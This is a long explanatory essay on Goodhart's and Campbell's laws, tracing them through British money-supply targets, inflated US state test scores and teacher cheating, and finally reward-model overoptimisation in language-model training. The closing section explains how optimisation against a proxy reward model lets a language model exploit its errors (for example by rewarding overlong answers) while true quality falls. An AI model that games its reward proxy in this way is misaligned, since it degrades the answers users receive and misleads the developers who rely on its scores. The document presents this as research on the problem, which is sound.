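Goodhart formulated his law while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, which hoped to use the money stock to gauge how fast spending was growing. After the government changed the rules, banks and companies did business differently, and the relation between money and spending that economists had measured under the old rules stopped holding. Unlike the Chinese officials who falsified GDP, nobody in Britain falsified the money figures.

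### The money-demand equation

A money-demand equation predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates. A Bank of England economist, Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), used a typical version:

log *M* = *a* + *b* × log *Y* + log *P* − *c* × log(1 + *r*)

*M* is the amount of money people want to hold, *Y* is real income, *P* is the price level and *r* is the interest rate on alternatives such as government bonds. If all prices double, people need twice as much money to buy the same things, so log *P* has a coefficient of 1. When bonds pay more, people hold less money. They take time to adjust, so Hacche assumed that each quarter they close a fixed fraction of the gap between the money they hold and the amount they want to hold.

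The Bank's two main measures of money were M1, which consisted of cash and current accounts, and M3, which added deposits that earn interest. In Hacche's estimates for 1963 to 1971, a 1% rise in real income eventually raised M3 by 0.45%. If the government wants real income to grow by 3% and prices by 5%, and interest rates stay the same, M3 should grow by about 5 + 0.45 × 3 = 6.35%. If it grows by 10% instead, spending is probably rising too fast, and the Bank can raise interest rates until money growth slows.

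This works only if the equation is reliable. The Radcliffe Report, an official inquiry of 1959, had denied any stable relation between money and spending. But in 1970, Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett found a fairly stable equation for both M1 and M3. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalls that the Bank used this result to argue for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending. If interest rates had a predictable effect on the money stock, the Bank no longer needed to tell each bank how much it could lend.

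### The reform of 1971

The government agreed, and in September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control ended both the lending limits and the cartel through which the main high-street banks had set their interest rates. These banks had all paid interest on deposit accounts at 2 percentage points below the Bank of England's own rate. After the reform, they began to bid against each other for large deposits.

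Hacche tested how well equations estimated on pre-reform data predicted money holdings after the reform. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by 100%. The M3 equation predicted too little money in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice its normal size. The M1 equation's errors were that large in only two quarters.

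Some of the new money came from "round-tripping". Suppose a large company could borrow from its bank at 10% while another bank was paying 10.5% on large deposits. The company could borrow £10 million, deposit it and make £50,000 a year. M3 would rise by £10 million, although nobody had spent anything.

The old data could not have shown how people would respond to such offers. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains that the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant for the whole period, so economists could not estimate the effect of changing it. Hacche's equation fitted better when he added the new market rate on large deposits, but the other coefficients also changed, so the new rate did not fully explain the failure.

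Goodhart had expected some of this. In February 1971, he told colleagues that M3 would be misleading after the reform and that they should concentrate on M1. The Bank's paper to the Treasury included only a muted version of this advice. The paper also pointed out that imposing lending limits had never measurably affected M3, which suggested that removing them would not either. But the reform also ended the cartel.

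Goodhart described the experience in *Problems of Monetary Management*, one of his two papers for the 1975 Sydney conference. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies it as the first paper to mention the law. He had noticed that money-demand equations went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that they almost always failed worst for the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. The law appeared only in a footnote. By 2003, Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen had written a chapter on its origins and implications for monetary policy in *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*.

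### The broad-money targets

The surge in M3 in 1972 and 1973 helps explain why British governments went on to target broad money even though its equation had failed so badly. The surge came shortly before inflation rose above 25% in 1975, and many monetarists, who blamed inflation on excessive money growth, concluded that M3 was the measure to control. Goodhart thinks much of the surge was artificial, though he accepts there was also a real boom. Oil prices and the indexing of wages to prices pushed up inflation as well.

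The Labour government published Britain's first money target during the sterling crisis of 1976. It soon settled on £M3, the part of M3 held in sterling. Hotson, who was a junior economist at the Bank of England for most of this period, stresses in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that officials based the targets on an accounting identity, never on a money-demand equation. Roughly, £M3 grows by the amount the government borrows, minus the bonds it sells outside the banking system, plus new bank lending and inflows from abroad. A target for £M3 therefore put pressure on ministers to borrow less, which Hotson regards as its real purpose.

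Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, which took office in 1979, relied on £M3 much more heavily. In March 1980, it announced four years of target ranges for £M3 growth, falling from 7–11% to 4–8%. The Bank had warned that the link between £M3 and spending was too weak to justify such targets, but the government published them without caveats.

The table shows the target range the government set each spring, the approximate growth of £M3, and retail price inflation in the calendar year in which the target period began.

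| Target period | Range for £M3 | Growth of £M3 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | 18% | 18% |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 13% | 12% |
| 1982–83 | 8–12% | 11% | 9% |
| 1983–84 | 7–11% | 10% | 5% |
| 1984–85 | 6–10% | just under 10% | 5% |
| 1985–86 | 5–9% | 15% | 6% |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | 19% | 3% |

Much of the first overshoot came from the end of the "corset", a control Goodhart had devised in 1973 that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks learned to avoid it by guaranteeing a company's IOU, which the company could then sell to an investor. The company got its loan, but no deposit appeared in £M3. After the government abolished exchange controls in 1979, banks could also avoid the corset by moving business abroad, so the government dropped it in June 1980. The Bank expected £M3 to rise by a little over 2% that month as business returned to the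 banks, but it rose by nearly 5%.

Monetary policy looked far too loose judging by £M3, but tight on most other evidence. The Bank's main interest rate had reached a record 17% in November 1979, the pound was so strong that manufacturers struggled to export, and the economy was in recession. The government cut interest rates by 1 percentage point in July 1980 and by 2 more in November, although £M3 was still above its target range. Goodhart recalls that officials waited anxiously for several years for the extra money to push up spending, but it never did. Inflation fell at about the rate the government had hoped for, mainly because of high interest rates, the strong pound and a tougher line with trade unions.

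The government met its targets from 1982 to 1985 partly because it had relaxed them. The 1980 plan had set ranges of 5–9% for 1982–83 and 4–8% for 1983–84, and £M3 would have overshot both. Ministers also did not try to reverse earlier overshoots. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament, the chancellor blamed "special factors" for the rapid growth of 1980 and set the next range from the level that £M3 had reached.

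Nigel Lawson, who became chancellor in 1983, suspended the £M3 target in October 1985. He revived it the following spring with a much higher range, then dropped it for good in the autumn. By then, he described the government's main objective as slower growth in total spending. Hansard's *Monetary policy* (1986) records that an opposition MP, Jack Straw, interrupted him to ask, "What about money supply?" The 1987 Budget set a range only for M0, a narrow measure consisting mostly of notes and coins.

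### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas gave a more systematic account of such failures in 1976. He argued that the coefficients in economists' models depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so they change when policy changes. A model with two equations shows how:

*m*ₜ = ρ × *m*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *m*ₜ − (the *m*ₜ that people expected)

The first equation is the policy rule. Money growth in year *t*, measured relative to its usual rate, is a fraction ρ of last year's figure plus an unpredictable amount *e*. The second describes how people behave. Output rises 1% above normal for each percentage point of money growth that they did not expect. People know the rule, so they expect ρ × *m*ₜ₋₁, and therefore

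*y*ₜ = *m*ₜ − ρ × *m*ₜ₋₁

Suppose ρ has been 0.5 for decades. An economist who fits an equation to the data will find a coefficient of 1 on this year's money growth and −0.5 on last year's. A minister asks what would happen if the government kept money growth 4 points above its usual rate forever. The equation gives 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, so output would stay 2% above normal.

But under the new policy, this year's money growth always equals last year's, so ρ is now 1. People soon expect the full 4 points, and output returns to normal. The coefficient on last year's money growth has changed from −0.5 to −1, although people still respond to surprises as before. The economist's estimate of −0.5 depended on both that response and the old policy rule.

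In *Goodhart’s law*, Goodhart writes that his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is somewhat more general. The events of 1971 fit the broader idea better than this particular model, because the change was in the interest rates banks offered on deposits rather than in people's expectations of money growth. In both cases, the old coefficients described behaviour under a policy that no longer existed. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, suggests that the link between money and income "may be merely a correlation produced by a specific set of regulations".

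### Targeting or deregulation?

Targeting may not have broken the relation. M3 departed from its predicted path in 1972 and 1973, three years before Britain published a target for it. M1, which excludes the deposits that banks had begun to compete for, stayed close to its predicted path. Canada abolished its own banking cartel in 1967, eight years before it adopted a published target, and Hacche notes that its money measures then behaved much as Britain's did after 1971. This suggests that deregulation was the main cause of the original breakdown.

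The economists Michael Artis and Mervyn Lewis argued instead at the time that the demand for money had not changed, and that people were temporarily holding more money than they wanted because the supply had grown too fast. Hacche replied that this would not explain why M1 showed no such excess, or why companies that supposedly had too much money kept borrowing more.

Attempts at control still played a part. The corset made £M3 less reliable because banks moved business to places where the Bank did not count it. Deregulation also resulted partly from reliance on the equation, whose stability the Bank had cited as a reason to end the lending limits. Goodhart and Lewis recount in *Michael John Artis* that Artis had made a related point about earlier decades, suggesting that lenders outside the banking system had grown because monetary policy was tight. On that view, a financial innovation that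 looks unrelated to control may be a response to it.

Goodhart's comparison of countries is the best evidence that choosing a measure as a target makes it fail, but he admits that it rested on limited observation. The US Federal Reserve later had similar trouble with M1, the measure that had held up in Britain, which fits his pattern, although American regulators were also changing the rules on interest-bearing current accounts at the time. The British case is therefore only modest evidence that targeting a measure is enough to make it fail. It is much stronger evidence that a relation measured under one set of rules may not hold after those rules change, even if the relation was the reason for the change.

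### Targeting inflation itself

Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, and the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it since 1997. The target is now 2% a year for consumer prices. With a money target, the Bank had to influence the money supply and hope that inflation would follow. An inflation target does not depend on a stable relation between the two. Sumner, in *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting*, argues that the law applies to intermediate targets such as the money supply, which matter only because they are supposed to move with the real goal. He favours a target for total spending in cash terms, much like the objective Lawson described in 1986.

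An inflation target also makes failure easier to recognise. When £M3 overshot in 1980, it was unclear whether policy was too loose or £M3 was no longer the indicator it had been. When British inflation reached 11% in 2022, people argued about the causes but agreed that the Bank had missed its target.

The Bank still needs statistical relations to forecast inflation, and these can break down too. Suppose rising wages usually lead to higher inflation a year later. If the Bank raises interest rates by just enough whenever wages accelerate, inflation will stay at 2%, and wages will no longer appear to predict it. An economist who looked only at the new data might wrongly advise the Bank to ignore wages. But the Bank can replace a forecasting rule without changing its target, whereas the failure of £M3 undermined the target itself.

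Inflation is also a proxy for a healthy economy. It was fairly close to target in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and did little to reveal the risks banks were taking.

### People who respond to a prediction rule

Goodhart later returned to the problem in machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Goodhart study a statistician who fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data and then publishes the rule. The people it scores can spend money or effort altering their data to get a more favorable prediction.

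Suppose a lender finds that each £1,000 of savings predicts 4 more points on a measure of creditworthiness. Applicants can inflate their savings by *x* thousand pounds, perhaps by borrowing from relatives for a day, which raises their scores by 4*x* points. They consider the trouble equivalent to losing *x*² points, so they choose *x* to maximise 4*x* − *x*², which gives *x* = 2. Everyone inflates their savings by £2,000, and every score is 8 points too high.

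The lender can correct this by subtracting 8 points from every score, which makes the predictions as accurate as they were with honest data. But applicants still go to trouble worth 4 points each, because anyone who stopped would score 8 points too low. The effort gains them nothing as a group, and the lender has no reason to care about it.

The right correction depends on what determines the cost of inflating savings. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people inflate their savings, those with more savings will add more pounds, so subtracting the same amount from everyone won't work. The lender has to give savings less weight instead. For example, if a weight of 3 points per £1,000 leads everyone to inflate their savings by a third, each £1,000 of true savings appears as £1,333 and earns the correct 4 points.

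Many machine-learning methods already shrink their weights towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this also reduces manipulation. In the first version of the example, halving the weight would cut the error from 8 points to 2. A statistician who cares only about accuracy will still shrink the weights too little, because the applicants bear the cost of manipulation.

These corrections assume that the statistician knows the cost and that everyone faces the same one. Suppose only half of the applicants have relatives who can lend them money. Their scores are 8 points too high and everyone else's are correct, so subtracting the average error of 4 leaves one group 4 points too high and the other 4 points too low. The lender can no longer tell real savings from borrowed ones. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), show that a decision-maker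 in this position can do better by committing to a flatter rule, which gives the data less weight than their accuracy alone would justify. This rule makes poorer use of the data, but people manipulate the data less, so they become more informative.

The Bank of England could not have made such a correction in 1971, because the cartel had left it with no evidence of how banks and depositors would respond to competition. Researchers can sometimes collect such evidence beforehand. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) reports a field experiment in Kenya that paid people to change how they used their phones, in order to measure how hard each kind of behaviour was to change. When people knew the rules and had a reason to manipulate them, rules that allowed for this difficulty predicted better than standard ones.

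## Test scores in American schools

American schools have been the best place to test Campbell's law because many states give pupils two tests in the same subject and attach rewards or penalties to only one. Researchers can use the other test to estimate roughly how scores would have changed without those stakes. The Bank of England had no such comparison for M3. If scores rise much faster on the test with stakes, the extra gain may not be learning.

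### Campbell's paper

Campbell set out his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on evaluating social programmes. Besides the police clearance rate, he described an experiment in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Private contractors gave disadvantaged children extra lessons and were paid according to how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions that would be on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal of raising scores on that test.

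Campbell thought achievement tests were useful as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once scores become the goal, he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and the teaching gets worse too. He had also heard rumours of less obvious tricks. A programme could give its opening test in a way that kept scores low, so that later scores looked better. Or it could admit only the children who had scored lowest, some of whom had just had a bad day and would do better next time without any help.

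Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Jeff Rodamar argued in *There Ought to Be a Law!* (2018) that Campbell came first. Manheim and Garrabrant say only that Campbell's law "arguably" came first, but Manheim later wrote without that qualification that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. The dates favour Campbell only if the Hungarian version already contained the law, because the printed paper dates from December 1976. The idea is older than either man's version. Campbell cited 1950s studies of Soviet factories and a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures.

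### How scores can rise without more learning

A test can include only a small part of what pupils are supposed to learn. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz, who has led much of the research on inflated scores, compared a test to a political poll. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions, but not if a campaign knows which thousand the pollster will call and courts only them.

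Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 skills, and the test always draws on the same 40. At first, pupils master half of the tested skills and half of the others, so they score 50% and know 50 skills. Teachers then notice which skills are tested and shift lesson time to them, until pupils master 32 of the 40 tested skills but only 18 of the other 60. The score rises to 80%, although pupils still know 50 skills.

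In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) call this reallocation. They distinguish it from coaching, in which pupils practise things that aren't part of the subject, such as eliminating implausible answers to multiple-choice questions. Reallocation can inflate scores even if every question on the test is good.

Researchers check for score inflation with an audit test, which covers the same subject but carries no rewards or penalties for schools. They usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils in every state. Each pupil answers only some of a large pool of questions, and no school or teacher receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare for it. In the example, a test that drew on all 100 skills would have shown no gain.

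The researchers compare gains rather than scores, because the two tests may differ in difficulty and pupils may not try very hard on NAEP. Such differences don't matter if they stay constant. But the gains can differ for reasons other than inflation. Weaker pupils may start skipping the state test, or pupils may begin to take it more seriously. The state may also have improved its teaching of worthwhile material that NAEP doesn't cover. A gap between the two gains is therefore evidence of inflation, but not an exact measure of it.

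### Kentucky and Texas

In 1991, Koretz and three colleagues published an early study of a school district they did not name. When the district switched to a new test, third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year. It recovered over the next few years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave some classes the old test again, and pupils now scored about half a school year lower on it.

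In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward schools whose results improved and penalise those whose results fell, using a new test based on the state's own teaching standards. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, by Koretz and Sheila Barron, investigated how much of the resulting rise in scores was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, while Kentucky's NAEP reading scores fell slightly. In mathematics, NAEP scores rose between 1992 and 1996, but scores on the state test rose about four times as much.

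Kentucky teachers credited the first score gains in their own schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

Scores on the Texas state test rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and its results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the results with those on NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the others, about the same as in the rest of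 the country.

By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils' scores was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. It was shrinking quickly on the state test but had grown slightly on NAEP. Some of the narrowing may have come from the state test being too easy, since pupils who already get nearly everything right have little room to improve.

Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than students nationwide. Gains on the state test were larger still, but much of the improvement was real.

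Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texan schools. Across individual pupils, scores on the state's mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on a different mathematics test. Across the schools' averages, the correlation was only 0.02, so a school's state result was almost useless for predicting its result on the other test. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores because pupils' good and bad days cancel out, and the schools' averages on the other tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other. Some schools may have prepared their pupils for the state test much more than others did. But 20 schools from one part of Texas are a small sample, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from it.

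### Cheating in Chicago

Coaching and reallocation are usually within the rules, but some teachers changed their pupils' answers. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and required pupils in some grades to pass a test to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the city's test records for signs of cheating by teachers.

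They looked for two signs of cheating in each classroom. The first was a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year, because altering answer sheets doesn't teach pupils anything. The second was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving identical answers to consecutive questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can occur by chance, but the two should rarely occur together in honest classrooms. Suppose there are 10,000 classrooms, and 5% show each sign. If the signs were unrelated, 5% of 5%, or 25 classrooms, would show both. If 125 show both, cheating probably explains about 100 of them. Using calculations like this, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Their method could not detect subtler forms of cheating,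 such as allowing extra time.

Chicago then allowed the method for detecting cheating to be checked by retesting more than a hundred classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in classrooms that had shown both a jump in scores and suspicious answers. Where scores had jumped but the answers looked normal, pupils kept nearly all of their gains, which suggests they had a good teacher.

Cheating at this rate could not explain gaps like Kentucky's. Even if it added a year's progress to every score in 5% of classrooms, the city's average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. The cheating resembles the fraud behind some of China's local growth figures, but most of the inflation in American test scores probably came from legal test preparation.

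### Real gains under No Child Left Behind

In 2001 Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which extended this kind of pressure to the whole country. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics, and every pupil was supposed to be "proficient" by 2014. Schools that kept missing their targets faced penalties that could end in closure.

The law counted pupils who reached a pass mark, so teachers had a reason to concentrate on those just below it. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a school with 100 pupils, of whom 50 are proficient, in a year when the target is 75. An exception let a school pass if it cut the number below the mark by a tenth, so five more proficient pupils would be enough. California also allowed for statistical error, which reduced the five to two.

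Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob nevertheless found real benefits in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). Some states already held schools to account for test scores before the law, so it changed less there. Dee and Jacob compared NAEP scores in these states with scores in the others, relative to each group's earlier trend. By 2007, fourth-grade mathematics scores had improved by 0.23 standard deviations more in the other states, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Eighth-grade mathematics also improved, particularly among groups with low scores, but Dee and Jacob found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

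These results come from NAEP, so score inflation on the state tests cannot explain them. The estimate assumes that the two groups of states would have stayed on their earlier paths without the law, which nobody can check directly. But the stakes seem to matter. According to Ho and Polikoff, early research found that states that only published schools' results did not see the same benefits as states that attached consequences to them.

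### What share of a gain is real?

The table compares gains on state tests with gains on NAEP, in standard deviations. The Texas figures come from Klein and colleagues, and the next four rows from Ho and Polikoff's review. The last row comes from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compared the two kinds of test nationwide.

| Pupils and period | State test | NAEP | NAEP gain as a share of state gain |
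|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, white fourth-graders, reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 42% |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 20% |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 25% |
| Four states, mathematics, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Four states, reading, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 33% |
| All states with comparable data, per two years, 2009–24, without the pandemic | 0.060 | 0.014 | 23% |

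If NAEP is a fair measure of learning, between about a fifth and a half of a typical gain on a targeted test was real, and the share tended to be higher in mathematics than in reading. The targets did not cause all of the real gain, since scores were also rising for other reasons. NAEP may also miss some of what pupils learned, so the rest of the gain may not all have been inflation.

The share also varied a great deal over time. In the national study, the two tests showed almost the same gain from 2011 to 2013. Since 2015, excluding the pandemic, state scores rose by an average of 0.04 every two years while NAEP scores fell slightly, so on average none of the reported gain appeared on NAEP. Over the whole period, the tests diverged by about 0.05 every two years, roughly half of what earlier studies had found. Reardon and colleagues do not determine how much of this divergence comes from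 inflation and how much from differences in what the tests cover.

Critics have questioned whether stakes cause the inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence "less than abundant" and criticizes the 1991 study for not naming the district or its tests. Comparisons across dozens of states partly answer this objection by showing that the gap is common. But most of them don't vary the stakes, so they can't separate the effect of stakes from other differences between state tests and NAEP. The Chicago evidence is more direct, because Jacob and Levitt found that cheating became more common when the stakes rose.

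An inflated score can still be informative if an audit test shows how to correct it. Since 2015, a state whose reported gain was 0.10 above the state-test average has typically had a NAEP gain only about 0.022 above the NAEP average. Suppose a state reports a two-year gain of 0.14, which is 0.10 above the state-test average of 0.04. The best estimate of its NAEP gain is then 0.022 above the NAEP average of −0.008, or about 0.014.

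Reardon and colleagues calculate that this correction reduces the state figure's typical error from 0.087 to 0.025. NAEP's own figure has a larger typical error, 0.046, because NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject. Combining the two tests reduces the error to 0.022. But the correction depends on past relations between the tests, so it would fail if teachers found new ways to raise state scores, much as the Bank's money-demand equation failed after 1971.

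### The multitask model

Even a real gain in mathematics may not be worth having if pupils lose more elsewhere. NAEP's mathematics test cannot show whether schools cut history to make time for extra mathematics. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed when rewarding one task does more harm than good by drawing effort away from another. One of their examples was paying teachers for test scores.

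Suppose a teacher puts effort *a* into material that the test covers and effort *b* into everything else, such as curiosity or subjects without a test. The school can pay her a bonus of *s* for each unit of *a*, but it can't measure *b*. She enjoys teaching, so each unit of either kind of effort is worth 6 to her. Effort is also tiring, and costs her

½*a*² + ½*b*² + *k* × *a* × *b*

where *k* is how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. Let *k* be 0.5. She adds effort to each task until another unit costs her as much as she gets from it, so

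*a* + 0.5*b* = 6 + *s*

*b* + 0.5*a* = 6

Without a bonus, the teacher puts 4 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 1.5, she puts 6 into the tested material and 3 into the rest. She works harder overall, and her pupils' scores go up.

If each unit of tested teaching is worth 2 to the pupils and each unit of other teaching is worth 6, the bonus lowers the total value of her teaching from 4 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 32 to 6 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 30. The school pays 1.5 for each extra unit of tested teaching, which is less than the 2 it is worth, but each extra unit also displaces half a unit of other teaching, which is worth 3. If other teaching were worth only 2 a unit, the same bonus would raise the total from 16 to 18.

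More generally, let tested teaching be worth *p* a unit and other teaching *q*. Raising the bonus by one unit adds 1/(1 − *k*²) units of tested teaching and removes *k* times as much of the other kind, so the pupils gain (*p* − *kq*)/(1 − *k*²). The rise also has two costs for the teacher. One is extra strain, which comes to *s*/(1 − *k*²). The other comes from luck in the scores, which makes her pay uncertain. If σ² is the variance of the luck and *r* is how much she dislikes risk, this costs her *r*σ²*s*. The bonus payment itself only moves money from the school to the teacher. The best bonus is the one at which the gain equals the two costs:

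*s* = (*p* − *kq*) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²))

When *p* is 2 and *q* is 6, the top of the formula is 2 − 3 = −1, so the school should pay no bonus. If *q* is 2 instead and scores contain no luck, the best bonus is 1, half what it would be if tested teaching were the teacher's only task. Luck in the scores reduces the best bonus further. When the two kinds of teaching support each other, *k* is negative and the best bonus is larger. For instance, a teacher whose pupils read well may find history easier to teach.

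Weak incentives work in this model because the teacher would teach the untested material even without a bonus. If she taught only for a bonus, paying none would leave the pupils with no teaching at all. The model also assumes that the school knows *k* and *q*, but nobody has measured them well. Computer scientists have since proved related results about proxies that leave out features people care about.

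Holmström and Milgrom suggested giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A school could pay specialist tutors by results and put its class teachers on a fixed salary. Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by the economist Derek Neal to use two separate tests instead. One would stay much the same from year to year so that officials could follow progress, but it would carry no stakes for teachers or schools. The other would determine the rewards, and its questions and format would change so much each year that coaching would hardly help. Its scores would not need to be comparable over time, because officials would use them only to compare pupils who had started from similar levels.

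Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed a cheaper version, in which the ordinary state test would include a few unfamiliar questions as a check on the rest. Ho and Polikoff note that state tests have little room for such questions. All of these changes would make it harder to inflate scores within a subject, but teachers would still have reason to neglect untested subjects.

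## Reward models in AI training

AI researchers can choose how hard to optimise a language model (a program that generates text) for a score, express that pressure as a number, and measure how performance on the true objective changes. To do something similar, a school district would have to raise the stakes on a test in small steps and measure after each one how much its pupils had really learned, which no district can do.

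### How a reward model works

Developers want a chatbot's answers to be helpful and accurate, but training requires a great many scores, and people need time to check each answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law that it therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. These predictions serve as the proxy objective.

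To collect the data, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and developers usually assume that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The training program adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the choices people made are as probable as possible.

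The reward model can then replace the people who compared answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the reward model may be scoring answers quite unlike the ones people compared.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise for the score without retraining the language model. In best-of-*n* sampling, they draw *n* answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure.

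Researchers measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. For each answer, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then average over the answers that the optimised system gives. The result is in nats. If a system picks at random from the 1% of answers with the highest scores, each of those answers has become 100 times more likely, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

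The distance for best-of-*n* follows from a short calculation. Let *u* be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. The best of *n* answers ranks below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. An answer at rank *u* is therefore *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this is log *n* + (*n* − 1) × log *u*, and log *u* averages −1/*n* among the winning answers, so

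KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This comes to about 0.6 nats for *n* = 4, 3.2 for *n* = 64 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. These values hold for any language model and any reward model, as long as no two answers tie.

Mild optimisation of a proxy can work well. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat a model trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites. But each doubling of *n* adds at most 0.7 nats, so the number of answers needed to go further grows quickly. In tasks such as summarising text, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 answers per question to get that far.

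### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Finding the point at which the true objective starts to fall takes many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each one and used the gold model to check the results.

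The proxy score kept rising as the pressure increased, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL distance, the gain in the gold score *R* followed two simple formulas:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks with a gain of 1 at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or about 150 answers per question. At *d* = 4, or 16 nats, the gain has disappeared. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the *d* at which it occurs.

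Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The Bank of England's money-demand equation failed a similar test after 1971, but Gao and colleagues had the advantage that the rules stayed the same between their two sets of data.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model's gold score could rise further before it fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score.

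A larger language model did not exploit the proxy's errors any sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. The method of optimisation mattered more than the model's size. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so distance in nats is a fair measure of optimisation pressure only when comparing runs that use the same method.

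Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law help to explain the curves. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the gold score plus random noise. If the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold on average. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after answers have become too long.

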